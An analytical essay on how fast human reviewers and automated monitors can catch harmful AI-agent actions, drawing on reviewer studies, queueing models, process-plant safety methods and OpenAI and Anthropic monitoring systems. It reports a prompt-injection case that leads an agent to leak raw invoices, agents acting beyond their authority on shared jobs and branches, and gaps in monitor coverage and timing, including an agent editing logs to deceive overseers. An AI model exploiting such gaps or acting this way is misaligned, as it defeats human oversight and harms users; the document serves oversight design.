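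Uber could have checked whether its operators were paying attention, because every test car had a camera facing the operator. But managers rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, partly to run more cars. A company that relies on human monitors for its AI agents should check the monitors' attention during ordinary shifts, especially if the agents almost never make mistakes.

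Automatic braking could have made better use of the last second and a half than any person. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but British researchers also tested the same car model on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and it either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

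When Uber resumed testing that December, it left Volvo's braking on and put two people in each car again. It had also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time without the operator's help.

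## How long a reviewer needs to judge an AI system's action

A driver who hears a takeover request knows to take the wheel, but someone reviewing an AI agent's action must first find out whether anything is wrong. In experiments published in 2026, this took people between 8 seconds and 11 minutes, depending on the task, and they still missed many errors. When alerts arrive faster than expected, the wait for a reviewer can also last longer than the review.

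### What the reviewer has to work out

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails and detecting that its output is wrong. To detect an error, the reviewer first reconstructs what the agent has been doing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The reviewer can spot the problem only by tracing the file's contents back to the raw invoice rows.

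The reviewer also has to check that the agent has the right target and the authority to act on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster, though that job could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Both commands would have looked normal to a reviewer who didn't know what the user had asked for.

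Finally, the reviewer has to weigh the alternatives. Refusing the auditor's file prevents the leak but leaves the job undone, while sending a new file with only the totals would prevent the leak and finish the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an approver has to keep the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions in mind, and argues that current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

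### What experiments have measured

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. In one group, 34 participants each approved or refused 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. Participants took an average of 142 seconds to judge all 18, or about 8 seconds per action.

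Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each and showed them one of four displays. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

Two other studies used harder tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm whether an agent had answered a research question correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. Some defects were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks.

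| Task | Typical time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an everyday action from a short description (Yan) | 8 s | 60% |
| Approve an action from a bare prompt (Hossain) | 16 s | 45% |
| The same, with the exact details of the command | 23 s | 57% |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 39 s | 68% |
| The same facts as the full log, with the consequence spelled out | 33 s | 76% |
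| Judge a finished agent run, standard display (Grunde-McLaughlin) | 233 s | 54% |
| The same, redesigned display | 221 s | 54% |
| Check code with a silent defect (Dissanayake) | 5.8 min if missed, 10.8 min if caught | 39% |

Hossain's times are medians and the others are averages. The 54% figures are calculated from averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published, which imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

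The tasks in the table differ too much to show that eight seconds is better than four minutes. Hossain's rows are easier to compare because they come from one experiment. People who saw the full log took more than twice as long as those who saw the bare prompt, and they approved far fewer harmful actions. If a company budgets 16 seconds because its reviewers usually answer a bare prompt in that time, it will get reviews that miss more than half of the harmful actions.

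The programmers' times are harder to interpret. Those who caught a silent defect spent five minutes longer on the task than those who missed it, but they spent some of that time fixing the code. The defects also varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. More time probably helps, but the study can't show that five more minutes would have been enough for the others to catch the defect.

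Reviewers can't reliably tell whether they have had enough time, either. Programmers missed a silent defect and rated their confidence in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they feel rushed can help a company understand their working conditions, but it is a poor way to estimate how many errors they miss.

As with drivers, the budget has to cover slow responses. Review times in Grunde-McLaughlin's study had a standard deviation of about 76 seconds, so some reviews probably took six minutes, even though a timer turned red after five.

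### What to show the reviewer

Most of the improvement in Hossain's experiment came from giving people the relevant facts. The best display showed four things:

- the user's original instructions, word for word
- the exact command, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record of the agent's actions
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, in a single statement
- the events that support the statement, with any gaps in the evidence marked

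The statement for the invoice case was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to compare this with the instruction to send only totals.

People who saw this display approved 24% of harmful actions, compared with 33% for those who had to find the same facts in the log. With only 20 people per display, that difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 harmful actions.

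AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly warns that showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality. It recommends adding the data sources, the possible consequences and the agent's reasoning, and saving all of this before the reviewer gets the notification. Otherwise the reviewer spends part of the response-time budget waiting for information or looking for it.

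There is a good case for reviewers reading the agent's reasoning last. In Grunde-McLaughlin's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The redesigned display included a checklist of the task's requirements based on the agent's own reasoning, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. People who missed an error were more confident with this display than with the standard one (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

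For a timed review, the display should also show how much time is left before the action becomes irreversible and what will happen if the reviewer stops the agent.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company had earlier put the figure at 93%.

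A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic's controlled test is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

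The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result while arguing that an automated check should replace most requests. But as in ordinary work, nearly every request in the test was harmless. In Hossain's experiment, by contrast, half of the actions were harmful, and even people with the bare prompt caught 45% of them. The two groups and their tasks differed in other ways too, but a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers will do as well in a normal week as they do in a drill full of attacks.

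Yan's results show that asking less often isn't enough. A second group of participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action.

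Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, since a person might welcome travel insurance they hadn't asked for. Yan also recruited part of the second group later than the others. Still, the participants had mostly postponed their decisions, and they were no stricter when the requests came.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or let the software run shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer, without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

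Experience also changes how people supervise the agent. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

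That may be a sensible way to write code, but it replaces approval before action with supervision during action, so the reviewer's time starts running when the agent acts. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many interruptions came before the harm was done.

### Two cases of very short review

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software checked each diagnosis against a list of conditions for which Cigna covered the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software sent the claim to a doctor to deny. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

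Cigna replied that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, took place after treatment, and paid 94% of the claims automatically. It said the software simply matched codes and did not use AI. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. The patients call the doctors' reviews rubber-stamping, while Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

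The court has dismissed the patients' main claim under federal benefits law but allowed their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

The second case involves targets for bombing. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that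 analysts had to examine each target independently.

Cigna's 1.2-second figure comes from company records and the 20-second figure from an officer's recollection, so the Cigna figure is better documented, although Cigna disputes it. Neither figure measures how many decisions were wrong. An average can also hide large differences between cases. A doctor who signs 50 denials in a minute may have studied one for most of that time and ignored the rest.

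A short review time can still rule out some kinds of checking. Adults read about four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five. If the average is right, the doctors can't have compared most claims with the patient's history. They might have glanced at two codes that software had already compared, but then the software provides almost all the protection. Similarly, 20 seconds may be enough to confirm that a target is male, but that check would miss nearly every man the system had wrongly marked as a militant.

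A company can run drills with planted errors to find the shortest time in which its reviewers still catch most of them. If a real approval takes less time than that, the safety case shouldn't count the review as a safeguard. A longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the action properly, because they may have been reading the wrong thing or answering email.

### How a queue uses up the time

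Suppose one person reviews the alerts from a company's agents. If 12 alerts arrive per hour and each review takes 4 minutes on average, close to the times in Grunde-McLaughlin's study, the reviewer spends 48 minutes of each hour on reviews.

But alerts don't arrive at even intervals. Three may come within a minute, and the reviewer can't make up for this by working ahead during a quiet spell. In the simplest queueing model, if *λ* alerts arrive per hour and the reviewer can finish *μ* per hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to the decision is

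$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1}{15 - 12}\ \text{hour} = 20\ \text{minutes}$$

Sixteen of those 20 minutes are waiting. The chance that an alert takes longer than *t* hours is

$$P(T > t) = e^{-(\mu - \lambda)t}$$

which is 5% for one hour. A second reviewer makes a large difference:

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to clear an alert | 20 min | 4.8 min |
| One alert in twenty takes longer than | 60 min | 14 min |
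| Alerts that take more than 10 minutes | 61% | 12% |

The last row matters in a case like the supplier payments, which the bank released after ten minutes. A third reviewer would cut the share of late decisions only from 12% to about 9%, because some reviews take more than ten minutes even if they start at once. The company would gain more from a longer hold or a clearer display than from a third reviewer.

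When a queue is busy, slightly slower reviews also cause much longer delays. If the single reviewer takes 4.5 minutes per alert instead of 4, the average time to clear an alert rises from 20 minutes to 45. At 5 minutes, the backlog grows without limit. To clear 95% of alerts within ten minutes, the reviewer would have to average two minutes per alert, half the time a proper review takes. A manager who sets such a target without adding staff encourages reviewers to approve by habit.

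The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Reviewers take alerts in order, without skipping any or taking breaks. The two reviewers share one queue and work equally fast. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the single reviewer's average would fall to 12 minutes.

Real delays can also be longer than the model's estimates. One fault may set off alerts from several agents, much like the larger alarm floods that process plants have to plan for. If six alerts arrive together when the queue is empty, a single reviewer needs 24 minutes to clear them all. Reviewers' attention also tends to fade during a long shift.

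Sorting the alerts by urgency can help. If software correctly identifies the one urgent alert each hour and moves it to the front of the queue, the single reviewer will clear it in about 7 minutes on average. But if the software mistakes an urgent alert for a routine one, that alert will wait with the rest.

A company can check these estimates against its own records. AWS recommends logging when each notification goes out and when the reviewer responds. The time between the two includes both the wait before the review and the review itself, so the budget should be based on the longer times recorded during the busiest hours.

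## How process plants credit alarms, operators and automatic shutdowns

Process plants may count on an operator to respond to an alarm, but engineers usually assume the response will fail one time in ten. They combine that figure with the automatic shutdown's failure rate to estimate how often an accident will still happen. The estimate holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. If they share one unreliable sensor, accidents could be fifty times as frequent as estimated.

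### Multiplying the layers

Engineers call the method layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow. The analysis starts with an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, and an estimate of how often it happens. The analysts then list the independent protection layers, which are safeguards that can each prevent the accident without help from the others. They give each layer a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. The accident rate is the product:

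$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{event}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots$$

Suppose a hazard arises once in ten years, the operator layer fails on one demand in ten and the automatic shutdown on one in a hundred:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

That is one accident in 10,000 years. If the company's target is lower, it has to add a layer or improve one.

Chambers (2020), an engineer at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), works through a more realistic case in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. A petrol tank overflows and explodes, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. Staff fill the tank 50 times a year and connect the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, or 0.25 times a year. The level gauge sticks once in ten years, but this matters only while the tank is filling,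 about 14% of the time.

| | Wrong tank connected | Level gauge sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 0.25 | 0.0137 |
| Alarm and control-room operator | 0.1 | **1** |
| Second operator checks the level | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Calm weather and ignition | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| **Explosions per year** | **0.000006** | **0.0000033** |

The 1 in the last column means the alarm is certain to fail, because it relies on the stuck gauge. If the analyst had given the alarm the usual 0.1, this kind of explosion would have looked ten times rarer.

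Chambers adds up the risk from five initiating events and gets one explosion in about 46,000 years, compared with a target of one in ten million years. To meet the target, the plant needs a further safeguard that fails no more than once in 220 demands. A company that looked only at the worst single cause would have accepted one failure in 60 demands. The figures are illustrative, and HSE doesn't endorse them for other plants.

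### When an operator's response counts

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, describe what a plant must do before it can credit a person. They are process safety consultants, and their conditions largely follow the industry's own guidelines:

- The alarm is unambiguous, and it doesn't depend on the equipment that failed.
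- The operator has written instructions for that alarm, including how to tell whether it is real.
- There is enough time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it.
- Everyone who might be on shift has been trained, including holiday cover.
- The company checks the response, preferably with drills, and audits the records.

The operator must also be independent of the initiating event. If an operator opens the wrong valve, the plant can't take credit for the same operator noticing the mistake and closing the valve. The cause of the mistake, such as tiredness or a misleading instruction, may still be present when the alarm sounds.

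A response that meets the conditions normally gets a failure probability of 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* allows a company to claim a lower probability, but the whole alarm function then counts as a safety instrumented system and falls under the stricter IEC 61511 standard. Few companies could justify such a claim. Bridges and colleagues put the chance of failure at one in ten "or a little better" even with excellent training, procedures and working conditions.

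### Where the time limits come from

Bridges and colleagues want the operator to finish within half the process safety time, to leave a margin. They also want the allowed time to exceed 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. The company must support the 0.1 figure with a calculation or drills, rather than assume it, if experts think the operator has less than 15 minutes in total, if several people have to act together, or if the operator can't see whether the action worked.

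Suppose a tank will overflow 40 minutes after its level rises above the alarm limit, and the operator has half that time to respond. The alarm takes a minute to reach the operator, the decision takes 10 minutes and closing a valve by hand takes 6. The response takes 17 minutes in total, which is within the 20-minute limit. If the plant had no alarm and relied on an operator who walked past every four hours, detection alone could take that long.

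The method allows a fixed 10 minutes for the decision if the unit is complex and 5 minutes if it is simple. It gives no credit to an operator who has to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before, however much time is available.

The allowance comes from a 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear plants by Swain and Guttmann. Their figures suggest that a control-room worker has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within 10 minutes, and a 99% chance within 40. So chemical plants are using a number from a different industry and from control rooms that predate modern displays. If one diagnosis in ten is wrong, misdiagnosis alone accounts for the allowed 0.1 chance of failure, before counting the chance that the operator misses the alarm or turns the wrong valve. Good written instructions have to reduce these errors enough to bring the total back to 0.1.

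Britain's nuclear regulator normally allows three times as long as the chemical industry does before a safety case can count on operators. The chemical industry's shorter times are easier to defend because it gives operators little credit, and the plant still has to plan for the operator to fail one time in ten.

### Why the sensor, alarm and operator count once

When a tank is filling too high, a sensor detects the high level, an alarm alerts the operator, and the operator closes a valve. HSE treats these steps as one function because the tank overflows if any of them fails. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) requires a complete protection layer to be able to "detect – think – do".

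Suppose the sensor fails on 2% of demands, the alarm on 1%, and the operator, including the valve, on 6%. The chance that the chain fails is

$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.94) = 0.088$$

or about one in 11. An analyst who counted three layers would multiply the failure probabilities instead and get one in 83,000. A sensor with nobody to act on it prevents nothing, and neither does an operator who never hears about the problem.

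The automatic shutdown gets separate credit because it can complete the same chain by itself, using its own sensor, a valve and a controller that determines when to close the valve. *The Law of Stop* explains that engineers commonly design the shutdown so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state. Many faults therefore cause an unnecessary shutdown rather than leave the plant unprotected. A company still has to justify using the 0.01 in the first example. The trip on Chambers's petrol tank didn't meet IEC 61511, so it got only 0.1.

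Plants use operators partly because a person can recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running, whereas an automatic shutdown would stop it unnecessarily.

According to Chambers, HSE would reject a claim of separate credit for an operator who uses the control system's own sensor and alarm, closes a valve that belongs to another layer, or has other work competing for their time. The petrol tank example from 2020 seems to break the valve rule, because the second operator stops an overflow by setting off the automatic trip. If the trip's valve sticks, both layers fail. Even specialists can overlook a shared part when each layer has its own row in a table.

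### When two layers share a sensor

Return to the hazard that arises once in ten years. The company expects one accident in 10,000 years, but the alarm and the automatic shutdown both take their reading from one sensor, which fails on 5% of demands. When it fails, the operator hears nothing and the shutdown doesn't start:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005 \text{ per year}$$

That is one accident in 200 years if everything else works perfectly, or one in 196 years if the other parts of the two layers fail as often as the company assumed. A better shutdown controller or a faster operator would make almost no difference, because neither can respond without a reading.

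A second sensor does help. The table assumes that the 0.1 and 0.01 cover everything except the sensors:

| Arrangement | One accident in about |
|---|---|
| Sensors that never fail | 10,000 years |
| One shared sensor, fails on 5% of demands | 200 years |
| Two such sensors that fail independently | 1,160 years |
| Two such sensors, with a tenth of failures hitting both | 800 years |

The last row is more realistic than the third because two sensors of the same make can clog in the same way, or a technician may calibrate both wrongly. Using a different kind of sensor for the shutdown reduces the first problem, and having another technician calibrate it reduces the second.

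The table also shows that adding a second sensor doesn't restore the original figure of 10,000 years. A shutdown whose own sensor fails on 5% of demands never had a failure probability as low as 0.01, so the company needs a sensor that is more reliable as well as separate.

In practice, analysts miss shared failures. After the Buncefield explosion, HSE reviewed early analyses of tank overflows. The Process Safety Leadership Group's 2009 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, lists the errors in those analyses, including overoptimistic figures for human error, counting the benefit of operators' tasks twice, and ignoring equipment failures with a common cause. According to Chambers, tank filling before the explosion relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risks. Afterwards the industry added an electromechanical last layer of protection.

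An attacker can also defeat safeguards that would never fail together by chance. *The Law of Stop* describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Failure rates based on worn-out parts don't predict how often such attacks will happen. If an AI monitor reads the same log as the human reviewer, an error in that log can mislead both, and an agent that can edit the log can deceive both deliberately.

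### How many alarms an operator can handle

A single alarm in a quiet control room is easy to notice, but an operator's response to it deserves much less credit if hundreds of other alarms arrive at the same time.

Three publications set the usual limits on alarm rates: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and the guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three put the most one operator can manage over the long term at about 12 new alarms an hour. EEMUA's recommended average is half that, one every ten minutes. The magazine says the targets draw largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees, so they are better treated as a starting point than as a measured limit of human ability.

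Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with what plants actually had:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

At the recommended rate, an operator would see about seven high-priority alarms a day. In oil and gas, the figures imply 420 a day, or more than 17 an hour. That exceeds the long-term limit even without the less urgent alarms. These figures are 15 years old, and many plants have since reduced their alarms.

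If every alarm needed the 10 minutes that Bridges and colleagues allow for a decision on a complex unit, the recommended rate of six alarms an hour would fill the operator's whole shift. The rate is workable only because most alarms should be minor.

Averages also hide the worst moments, which are the ones that matter for a safety case. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* describes an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five.

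On July 24, 1994, an explosion hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling*. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. If each alarm took only ten seconds to read, they would have needed 23 minutes between them just to read them all.

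The operators had problems besides the alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and an overview might have helped them see that sooner.

An alarm flood undermines the independence that the calculation assumes. The fault that requires operators to respond also sets off the alarms that overwhelm them, so they are least reliable when their response is needed. An analyst who takes a failure probability of 0.1 from a drill with one alarm, then applies it to a fault that triggers two hundred, will underestimate the risk. The same happens if ten safety calculations each assume that the same operator is free to respond, and a power failure causes all ten hazards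 at once.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to complete it. Events that require no action shouldn't trigger alarms. The second edition of IEC 62682 (IEC, 2022) has a separate clause on "allowable response time".

### Can one number describe a person?

Many engineers dislike assigning a failure probability to a person the way they would to a valve. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* says some companies give operators no credit because human error is so hard to estimate and measure. Similarly, ISA (2016) says the industry had struggled for decades to manage alarms, and that having to quantify how much risk they remove made the job harder.

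One problem is that an operator's credit depends heavily on how someone rates conditions at the plant. Bridges and colleagues offer a formula that starts from a very low error rate and multiplies it for lack of practice, fatigue, poor instructions and so on. For an operator who practises a response once a year under good conditions, it gives a failure probability of about 0.02. But they consider it normal in the industry for written procedures to be no more than 75% accurate, which multiplies the figure by 20, and for operators to be slightly tired, which doubles it. The failure probability is then 0.88, and the operator gets no credit.

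HSE warns that such methods need expert users and are prone to user error. Chambers adds that analysts often work at a desk without studying the task, and take data from situations unlike the one they are assessing. A person's reliability may also change after the analysis. Perhaps the most serious complaint is that calculating the number can distract engineers from preventing the mistakes.

The main reply is that a plant has to decide how good its automatic shutdown must be, and it can't do that without assuming something about the operator. Leaving the operator out assumes that the response always fails. That is safe, but it may lead the company to install trips that stop the plant for every false alarm. HSE's preferred compromise is to study the task before estimating the error rate. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, describe a tool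 that Dow Chemical built to help its safety teams judge more consistently how much credit to give the operator's response.

Drills provide better evidence than any formula. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies. In each, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Every operator took the correct action within the time available, which ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes.

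With no failures in 98 attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate because real emergencies are more stressful, which gives 6%. That is within the 0.1 (10%) limit, but the drills didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm, because they were handed a card. If operators missed more than about 4% of real alarms, the total failure rate would exceed the limit. The estimate also pools 12 different alarms, each tested between 5 and 12 times, and assumes that operators handle them all equally well.

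So 0.1 makes more sense as a limit on the credit a company can claim than as a measurement. A company may use it if it meets the conditions, and should otherwise use 1. This rule is crude, but it stops an optimistic analyst from claiming that a well-trained operator fails only once in a thousand demands.

When the operator can't be given enough credit, a simple mechanical device may do better. One example is a captive key, which stays locked in one valve until an operator puts that valve in the right position. The operator then needs the key to move the next valve. Bridges and colleagues give this device a failure probability of 0.01. It costs $500 to $1,000 and doesn't depend on anybody noticing an alarm.

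## Whether automated AI monitors should count toward the budget

There is a reasonable case for counting automated monitors toward the budget, because they can do for an AI agent what alarms and automatic shutdowns do for a chemical plant. How much a monitor should count depends on what happens after it flags an action. If it alerts a person, it uses up some of the available time, but if it blocks the action, the person's speed doesn't matter. Either way, it doesn't help with the harmful actions it misses, and companies often don't know how many there are.

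### Four jobs a monitor can do

| What the monitor does | Effect on the response-time budget |
|---|---|
| Alerts a person | Its delay uses up part of the time available |
| Pauses the action until a person decides | It adds time, if the pause starts before the point of no return |
| Stops the action itself | It works as a separate automatic layer, with no human time to count |
| Clears the action so that nobody looks | It replaces the person, so the human steps drop out of the budget |

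In the supplier-payment example, the bank released the batch after 600 seconds and the halt took 390. If the monitoring software checked the payment log only every five minutes, the alert could reach the clerk up to 300 seconds later. The halt could then take up to 690 seconds, 90 seconds after the bank had released the money.

Suppose instead that the software can tell the bank to hold the batch. With the original delays, the hold would start after 55 seconds, and the clerk could then spend the whole afternoon comparing account numbers. Pausing the agent instead wouldn't help, because the bank already has the batch and would still release it on schedule.

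If the software withdraws the batch itself, the clerk's speed no longer matters, but a false alarm means suppliers get paid late. The software could also release batches without showing them to the clerk when it finds nothing wrong. That leaves no human time to budget, so the margin will look adequate however many bad batches get through. A monitor that clears actions therefore needs separate evidence of how often it is wrong.

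One monitor can do several of these jobs. Anthropic says auto mode, the automatic check in its coding agent Claude Code, approves most actions and blocks some. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and calls in a person. A safety case should assess each job separately.

### How soon an alert reaches a person

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of completion. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest severity level.

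The 30 minutes started when the session ended. If an agent deleted a database ten minutes into a two-hour session, the alert could arrive 140 minutes after the deletion. The monitor was therefore mainly useful for reviewing actions afterward, and a shorter delay would have made it more valuable for security.

OpenAI has expanded the system since then. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the monitor now checks internal coding agents whenever they finish a turn of work or condense their earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the same changes.

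That figure is no use at night for most of OpenAI's work. False alarms are too common for the company to page people around the clock for every alert, so it does this only for the training of its most advanced models. Other alerts page people only during office hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal coding agents. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until someone arrives on Monday morning.

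Even a low false-alarm rate can fill a reviewer's time. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. At the earlier pace of 3.75 seconds a step, an agent takes 960 steps an hour and would set off about four false alarms. Three such agents would produce the 12 alerts an hour that kept a single reviewer busy in the queueing example. Anthropic avoids this by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm causes one retry without involving a person.

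A monitor can also be very fast without shortening the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds, using only a short instruction and a few words of output. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system flags conversations for later investigation and doesn't block anything. The system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which may prevent later harm, but it shouldn't be credited with stopping the conversations it flags.

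### Whether the stop comes before the action

OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, rather than before each step. It can stop a conversation, but an action may already be complete by then, and stopping doesn't undo it. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

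The service's coverage depends on how a developer connects to the model. It monitors some requests and can block them. For others, it can send an alert but won't automatically stop anything. It doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface. An alert that a request has been paused confirms only that the system registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

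Such a service can reasonably earn credit for limiting harm that accumulates, but not for preventing a single irreversible deletion.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off any job on its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a monitor can itself order the stop and that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order. At 3.75 seconds a step, an agent could take nine more steps in that time. The fastest run in the storage example reached the deletion in 15 seconds.

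The 35 seconds also exclude the time before the order. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to raise the alarm, the whole response takes 15 minutes and 35 seconds, so a faster stop would make almost no difference.

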